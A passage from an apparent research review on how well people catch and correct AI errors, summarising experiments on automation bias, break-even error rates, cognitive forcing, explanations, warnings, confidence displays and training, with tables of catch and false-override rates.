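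Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. On average, each physician withheld it from ten more patients in the second group, and about five fewer patients recovered as a result. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, the physicians gave average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

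The second experiment, with another 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

Part of the problem was that the physicians' choices determined what they could learn. A physician who treats 78% of 30 patients sees many recoveries among the treated patients but has only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. When many patients recover without treatment, a useless drug then looks effective.

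The physicians may not have been careless. They knew nothing about the disease, had no information about the patients except the label, and weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable under those conditions, but argue that the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries. The experiments don't give a catch rate, because the paper reports average treatment decisions and ratings, not how many physicians realised that the labels were false.

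### Noticing an error and correcting it

A person may notice an error and still not correct it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured noticing and correcting separately in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without it. They then saw its scores and reasons, marked how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings.

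The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the original. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the 80 correct scores. They objected more often to larger errors, from 29% of the scores that were two points off to 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

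Suppose that every objection changed the decision, so that it fixed a wrong score or spoiled a right one. The catch rate would be 0.44 and the false override rate 0.10. Review would then break even when the AI's error rate is

0.10 / (0.44 + 0.10) = 18.5%

If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, review by these experts would reduce the error rate to 23.8%. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, their review would raise the error rate to 14.6%, because they would remove 44 errors per 1,000 outputs but add 90.

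Experts revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. This can be reasonable, because the experts had already recorded a rating and had no reason to change it if it was sound. But where the AI's score stands unless a reviewer changes it, noticing a mistake without correcting it has the same result as missing it. The 44% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these errors that such reviewers would correct.

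It may also be too high for naturally occurring errors. The researchers kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. One video on cell division placed DNA replication at the wrong stage, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without the AI. EduPanel caught that mistake, but if it had made the same mistake itself, these experts probably would not have corrected it.

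### How good can the AI be before review stops helping?

The table applies the same break-even formula to the other experiments. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is higher than the figure in the last column. Some entries are calculated from published counts or averages, and those for Qazi and colleagues assume that both groups did equally well on unaltered cases.

| Task | Participants | AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even AI error rate |
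|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing, drugs with an alert (Lyell and colleagues) | 120 medical students | 50% | 36% | 8% | 19% |
| Prescribing, drugs without an alert (Lyell and colleagues) | The same students | About 14% | 22% | 5% | 19% |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
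| Reading mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | 10 screening readers | 47% | 39% for missed cancers and for false alarms | Not reported | – |
| Judging Barrett's oesophagus videos (Roser and colleagues) | 22 endoscopists | 15% | 36% | 19% | 34% |
| Diagnosing written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 44 physicians with AI training, in two groups | 50% in the flawed group | 54–62% | 10% | 13–15% |
| Simulated consultations, first diagnosis (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 13 family doctors | 36% | 12% | 18% | 60% |
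| Scoring teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | 12 experts | 25% | 44% objected | 10% objected | 19% |

Review reduced errors in some of these experiments largely because the AI was wrong so often. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did much better than someone who accepted every flawed recommendation, but half of the AI's recommendations in that trial were flawed. At the rates in the table, none of the groups with a break-even figure would improve on an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases.

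People might override fewer correct answers from a more accurate AI, which would lower the break-even point. But rare errors and fatigue could also reduce the share of errors they catch. Many of the false overrides in the table come from people who gave their own diagnosis and were wrong. A reviewer who only approves or rejects finished work may override the AI less often.

In some studies, people catch far more of the mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in only a quarter of cases, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

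The largest improvement is in medical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a risk-reduction factor of about 8. Clinicians checking notes of their own consultations have an advantage over most of the people in the table because they may remember what was said. Omissions may still be particularly hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

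## Does making people think before they accept the AI's answer reduce errors?

In some experiments, people accepted wrong AI advice less often when a procedure made them think first. Total errors did not clearly fall in the experiments that also measured them, partly because people who reject more of an AI's answers also reject some that are right.

### Four ways to force a pause

Cognitive forcing came from medicine. Doctors used checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a rule that they must rule out an alternative. Designers of AI tools have mostly tried four versions:

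- Own answer first: the person records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and may change their mind.
- Delay: the AI's answer appears only after a wait, which gives the person time to form a view.
- Advice on request: the AI's answer stays hidden unless the person asks for it.
- Partial explanation: the AI shows only part of its reasoning, and the person has to work out the rest.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the psychological idea that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb, because careful reasoning takes effort. The theory is that people who use an AI for a while rarely weigh each piece of advice. Instead, they form a general rule, such as "this system is usually right", and apply it to every case. An explanation may not break the habit, since people can take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. A forcing procedure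 interrupts the habit at the moment of decision.

When people see the AI's answer also matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work by Green and Chen, who found that people made better decisions when they made an initial decision themselves before seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

The theory predicts that making people think before they accept an AI's answer will lead them to reject more wrong advice, but not that they will make fewer errors overall. If an AI is right 95% of the time, "this system is usually right" is a good rule, and people who abandon it will make fewer errors only if they replace it with a better one.

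### The first test

Buçinca and colleagues introduced forcing to research on AI advice with an experiment. They analysed results from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

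A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

The researchers compared six arrangements. One gave people no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the same explanation.

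When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% when they were made to think first. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, and the remaining choices in both cases were other wrong ingredients. People without the AI got 49% of the same meals right, so making people think first recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

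Across all meals, however, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the three quarters of meals the AI got right, which nearly cancelled out the improvement on the rest. Both groups did much worse than the AI alone.

The benefit was also smaller for the full task, which required choosing the right replacement as well as the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, people got both steps right 3% of the time without forcing and 9% with it. They accepted the AI's complete suggestion 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Support for the paper's main claim, that forcing reduces overreliance, therefore depends on whether one counts the ingredient choice alone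 or the full task.

The experiment can't show whether answering first, waiting, or asking for advice works best. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them.

### Right the first time, then persuaded

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's should help most when the person can do the task without the AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that got steadily worse. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise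 their own.

Participants read at the start that the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, it was right in 90% of cases in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were wrong almost twice as often as the AI. In the last, they corrected 58% of the AI's mistakes, but guessing at random would have corrected half, because there were only two possible answers. The 58% therefore looks better than it is when compared with the catch rates in the previous section.

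Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so part of the fall in their final accuracy came from people changing correct answers to wrong ones.

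Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed this, even when asked directly.

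This explanation is plausible, because to someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate, a disagreement looks like their own mistake. Answering first may make this worse, since the person then sees a disagreement whenever they were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers treat the explanation as tentative because they did not design the experiment to test it.

The harm in the last block is less certain than the lack of benefit. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the 13-point gap has a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points, based on the published figures. In that block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors.

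The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. A real system is also unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would usually have other information about the patient. Still, *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in decisions, cites other research in which forcing may have backfired by increasing automation bias.

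### Showing advice only when people disagree

A face-matching study had a more favourable result, though for a different reason than the theory suggests. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

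In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half. They requested it for 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with advice on request, because they often made mistakes that advice they hadn't requested would have corrected. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better with advice on request, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

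In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could choose whether to see a score for how similar the faces were. Offering this choice made no significant difference to accuracy either. Here, people who chose to see the score followed the AI less often, perhaps because they already doubted its verdict.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer visible from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Once the cases where no advice appeared are included, this experiment doesn't fit the conclusion Kokje and colleagues draw from all three, which is that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to use correct advice less.

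People who answered before seeing any AI advice accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.12% for people who saw the AI's answer from the start. But in another 1.92% of decisions, they made the same mistake as the AI in their first answer. Advice appeared only when they disagreed with the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again. In total, they shared the AI's mistake in 2.82% of decisions, more often than people who saw its answer from the start. They rejected correct advice less often, in 4.01% of decisions rather than 5.58%.

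So the procedure led people to catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, but also to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. The table compares these results with those of the food experiment. Some entries are calculated from published averages.

| | Food, advice shown immediately | Food, with forcing | Faces, advice shown immediately | Faces, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 25% | 25% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
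| Final answer repeats the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | 28% | 38% |
| Catch rate | 8% | 27% | 72% | 62% |
| False override rate | 28% | 33% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Residual error rate | 44% | 43% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Risk-reduction factor, compared with the AI alone | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

When people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, they made slightly fewer errors than the AI alone. But the improvement over showing the AI's answer immediately was not statistically significant, and the figures for how often people caught the AI's errors come from only nine pairs of faces that the AI got wrong.

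Participants were good at telling when to change their minds. They switched 59% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and 16% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Participants in the heart-sound experiment were worse at resisting wrong advice. This may be because faces are easier for people to judge, or because nobody told the participants judging faces that the AI was 96% accurate.

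### When less overreliance means fewer errors

Rejecting wrong advice removes an error only if the person then chooses the right answer. In a yes-or-no decision, the right answer is the only one left. With ten ingredients to choose from, people often pick another wrong one. In the food experiment, more than a quarter of all choices were wrong answers that the AI had not suggested.

Any extra right answers then have to outweigh the correct advice that people lose. Suppose forcing raises the catch rate by Δd and the false override rate by Δf. By the same reasoning as the break-even condition for review itself, total errors fall only if

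e × Δd > (1 − e) × Δf

In the food experiment, forcing raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points and the false override rate by about 5. With an AI that is wrong in 25% of cases, that removes 4.75 errors per 100 decisions and adds 3.75, a net reduction of one. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and people responded in the same way, forcing would remove 1.9 errors and add 4.5, so people would make more mistakes overall even though overreliance fell by the same amount. At these rates, forcing reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases.

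The face experiment shows that total errors can also fall while people repeat more of the AI's mistakes. Its participants overrode fewer correct answers, which matters more when the AI is right 92.5% of the time. An organisation would have judged this procedure a failure if it measured only how often staff accept wrong advice, and a success for the wrong reason if it measured only cases in which advice appeared on screen.

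If some errors do much more harm than others, a procedure that catches more of the harmful ones could be worthwhile even if total errors rise. But researchers can't show this from a fall in overreliance alone; they need to count each type of error.

### Partial explanations and forced questions

Evidence on partial explanations is limited. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by de Jong and colleagues (2025), who showed people part of an AI's solution and left them to complete the reasoning. People relied less on wrong answers than with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

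This result doesn't fit the theory well, because if people benefited from the effort of filling the gaps, the partial solution should have done better than the complete one. They may instead have benefited from having some of the AI's working to check, in which case hiding part of it only made checking harder.

Other researchers have tried making people answer questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts an AI had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked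 a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. Only the difference between those two groups was significant. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions is the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

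The results also depend on the method of analysis. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple averages, but the least accurate in a model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. In that model, its odds of being right were less than half those of the control group. Because the two analyses point in opposite directions, they are weak support for introducing the procedure at work.

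Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether having to write a response to a warning helped people resist a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance towards a brand. The 150 participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations with no intervention and 53.7% when a warning appeared during the conversation. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Writing a response did not clearly help and may have made the warning less effective.

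### Who benefits, and what it costs

Forcing may work best on people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by this trait, called need for cognition. On meals that the AI got wrong, people in the higher half completed the full task correctly 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. In the lower half, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, though, both groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points.

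In a larger experiment on psychiatric decisions, Vejandla and colleagues (2026, also summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues) tested three forcing procedures with 373 people who judged the risk of violence. None of the procedures reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

People may also resist the procedures. When the AI was wrong, participants in the food experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as health care and law to be more willing to accept the extra effort, but argues that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that require it.

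Even willing reviewers can check fewer outputs when they are forced to pause. The reviewer in the first section had time for 133 outputs a day. If a pause adds 30 seconds to each three-minute review, they can check only 114, and they have to catch about 58% of the errors in those outputs, up from 50%, to catch as many as before.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest procedures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and lead people to overrule fewer of the AI's correct answers. It would also require a way to predict when the AI is wrong and the person is likely to know better.

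## Do explanations, warnings, confidence scores and training reduce errors?

On average, explanations of an AI's answers reduce errors only slightly, if at all. They seem to help most when they make a wrong answer easy to spot. Warnings and displays of uncertainty often lead people to reject more wrong advice, but may also lead them to reject more correct advice. The evidence on bonuses, accountability and training is thinner, and most of it covers overreliance rather than total errors.

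### What explanations add on average

An explanation might list the factors that most influenced the AI's answer, highlight part of an image, or show similar cases. Designers hope that people who can see the AI's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments found by February 2022. In 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without an explanation, the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (g = 0.07, interval −0.15 to 0.30). People with explained advice did much better than people working alone (g = 0.59), but that benefit probably came mostly from the advice rather than the explanation.

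A larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), reached a similar result. It compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by a statistically significant but tiny amount (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's error rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would lower an error rate from 30% to 29.1%, a risk-reduction factor of 1.03.

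Even this estimate may be too high. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Although the average effect is near zero, some explanations may help a good deal and others may do harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

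### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. On this theory, most people won't check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task, so an explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier than starting from scratch.

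They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online. In the main task, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

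The highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on the smallest mazes, which they could easily solve by themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, although the researchers had predicted one. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall in an exploratory analysis.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

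In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer. But the display in effect marked the AI's errors, which a real system can do only if it can detect them.

The theory fits these results fairly well, but mazes are an unusually good case for it because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw in the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that common explanations, such as highlighting the words or image regions that influenced an answer, don't necessarily show whether the answer is right.

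The researchers also began two preregistered experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large, and they do not report the results. They suggest that even the long passages were easy to skim, so the explanation saved little effort. That is plausible, but the published support comes only from the task that produced the expected result.

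Background information can help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which some people saw background notes alongside an AI's answer. If an AI names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, for example, a note that he was American makes the mistake obvious. People who saw the notes agreed with 47% of wrong answers, compared with 61% for people who didn't see them. The notes also made people more confident in their own judgement, even when the notes were wrong.

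### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Language models can write fluent explanations of their diagnoses, which may help a doctor check a diagnosis or may only make it more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans.

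One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 (released in 2023) in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the diagnosis alone nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

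Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so the 7.2-point difference is not purely an effect of the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so GPT-4's 5-point improvement alone could have raised their accuracy by as much as 4.5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

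The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but its figures on wrong advice give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. The difference was clearer for correct diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from better advice and from radiologists accepting it more often.

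The ranked list made overreliance worse. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. All these rates come from only a few cases that GPT-4 got wrong.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, whether or not they had its help. As a safeguard, the radiologists would have added more errors than they removed, even with the best explanation.

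### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested two safeguards in a preregistered experiment with 400 people recruited online. One was a warning that the AI may be wrong, and the other was a display of uncertainty meant to show where. Each person answered two logic questions from a US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for good and bad advice to be about equally common.

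A control group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw one of three variations:

- a disclaimer at the end, asking them to verify the information
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer, so that they had to work it out

All three reduced overreliance in at least some analyses, but none significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice. They would have been right about half the time if they had accepted all the advice.

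The results with highlighting show why less overreliance did not mean fewer errors. When people's first answer to a logic question differed from the AI's, the control group switched to wrong advice 56% of the time and ignored correct advice 34% of the time. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 38% of the time but ignored correct advice 48% of the time. The increase in ignored correct advice could be due to chance, but it is large enough to cancel out most of the benefit.

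Highlighting would have a larger effect with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right in 90% of these disagreements and people behaved the same way, highlighting would raise the share of wrong decisions from 36% to 47%.

The trade-off was clearer when people had to work out the AI's estimate for themselves. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, they relied on bad advice 57% of the time, compared with 85% in the control group. But they also ignored helpful advice 33% of the time, compared with 9% in the control group. Many people may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict.

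The disclaimer worked best on the logic questions. People who saw it switched to wrong advice 44% of the time and ignored correct advice 29% of the time, both lower than in the control group. Bo and colleagues divide how often people follow helpful advice by how often they follow harmful advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, and no other variation raised it significantly.

This is weak evidence that disclaimers work. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The effect did not appear in the estimation task. The same disclaimer appeared under both good and bad advice, so it did not help people tell them apart, although it may have prompted some to look more closely. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

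Another problem with highlighting improbable words is that they aren't necessarily wrong. A model may divide its probability between two synonyms and assign a high probability to a false date. Passi and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, highlighting improbable words more than doubled people's accuracy when they researched cars with a language model, especially where the model had made mistakes. In another, it didn't help programmers, who worked faster and produced better code when the highlighting instead marked the parts they were likely to need to edit.

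### A benchmark score and a traffic light

The team that ran the trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses also reported a more promising result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All of them assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

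The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Reviewers then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each.

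The ratings came from three language models, each of which scored its confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

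The trial can't show which part of this display helped, because everyone in the treatment group saw all of it. The figure for ChatGPT's accuracy may have made physicians more cautious about every recommendation, or the ratings may have helped them see which ones to doubt. Separating the two effects would require one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another that saw only the ratings.

General caution is useful when half of the recommendations are wrong, as they were here, but it could increase total errors with a more accurate AI. A reliable rating for each case would still be useful then, because it could show physicians which recommendations to doubt.

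The ratings may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, rated recommendations that people had altered. In ordinary use it would have to detect its own mistakes, and whatever caused a mistake might also cause the model to miss it.

The 7.6 points also aren't a reduction in the error rate because the score, as in the team's earlier trial, covers more than the final diagnosis. A physician could gain points for better reasoning and still reach the same wrong diagnosis.

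### Bonuses, accountability and training

People may also check more carefully if they have more to gain. In one of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid each of 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

The larger bonus was generous for this kind of work. Someone who got every 50-cent maze right would have earned about $4 extra, as much as the team's standard fee for a session. The experiment measured only how often people accepted wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made them reject more correct ones.

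Accountability may have a similar effect, at least on people who are new to a task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid had not reported or to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

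By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful. Another reminder may do little for professionals who are already responsible for their decisions.

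Training seems to reduce some errors but not others. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared different instructions for a flight task with an automated aid. People who learned about automation bias were less likely to follow the aid's wrong advice, but just as likely to miss problems it had not reported. Such training might therefore do little for a radiologist whose software fails to mark a cancer.

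The two trials with Pakistani physicians can't settle the matter, because neither included an untrained group.

### Fewer errors, or different ones?

The table separates safeguards that lowered total errors from those that mainly replaced overreliance with underreliance. The maze figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. The percentages for the experiment by Bo and colleagues cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

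| Safeguard | Compared with | Effect | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, pooled (Schemmer and colleagues) | AI advice alone | Accuracy: g = 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | No clear change |
| Explanations, pooled (Haag) | AI advice alone | Accuracy: g = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Slightly lower, if at all |
| Highlighted route, largest mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | AI advice alone | Overreliance lower by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Lower |
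| Bonus of 50 cents, largest mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Bonus of 1 cent | Overreliance lower by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | Not reported |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Bare diagnosis | Accuracy 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) | Lower, partly because the AI was more accurate |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | Bare diagnosis | Accuracy about 2.5 points lower | No clear change, but more overreliance |
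| Disclaimer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | Ordinary advice | Followed wrong advice: 56% to 44%. Ignored correct advice: 34% to 29% | No significant change |
| Highlighted words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | Ordinary advice | Followed wrong advice: 56% to 38%. Ignored correct advice: 34% to 48% | No significant change, apparent shift to underreliance |
| Unstated answer, estimation (Bo and colleagues) | Ordinary advice | Relied on bad advice: 85% to 57%. Ignored helpful advice: 9% to 33% | No significant change, shift to underreliance |
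| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | AI advice alone | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) | Unclear, because the score also counts reasoning |

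## Do AI assistants and case routing help people correct more errors?

An AI assistant can make reviewers more accurate overall while leading them to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. Assistants have worked better when they pointed people to evidence they could check. Rules that send selected cases to a person have reduced errors in some experiments, but only when the AI's confidence reliably predicted its errors.

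An AI assistant helps a person judge a case, for example by listing possible answers or finding relevant documents. Case routing, which computer scientists call "learning to defer", uses a rule to decide which cases go to the person and which the AI handles alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the ideal rule, under which the AI hands over a case whenever the person is more likely to get it right. An organisation can combine the two by giving an assistant to the people who handle the routed cases.

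### More agreement, fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The judgements covered 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's decision.

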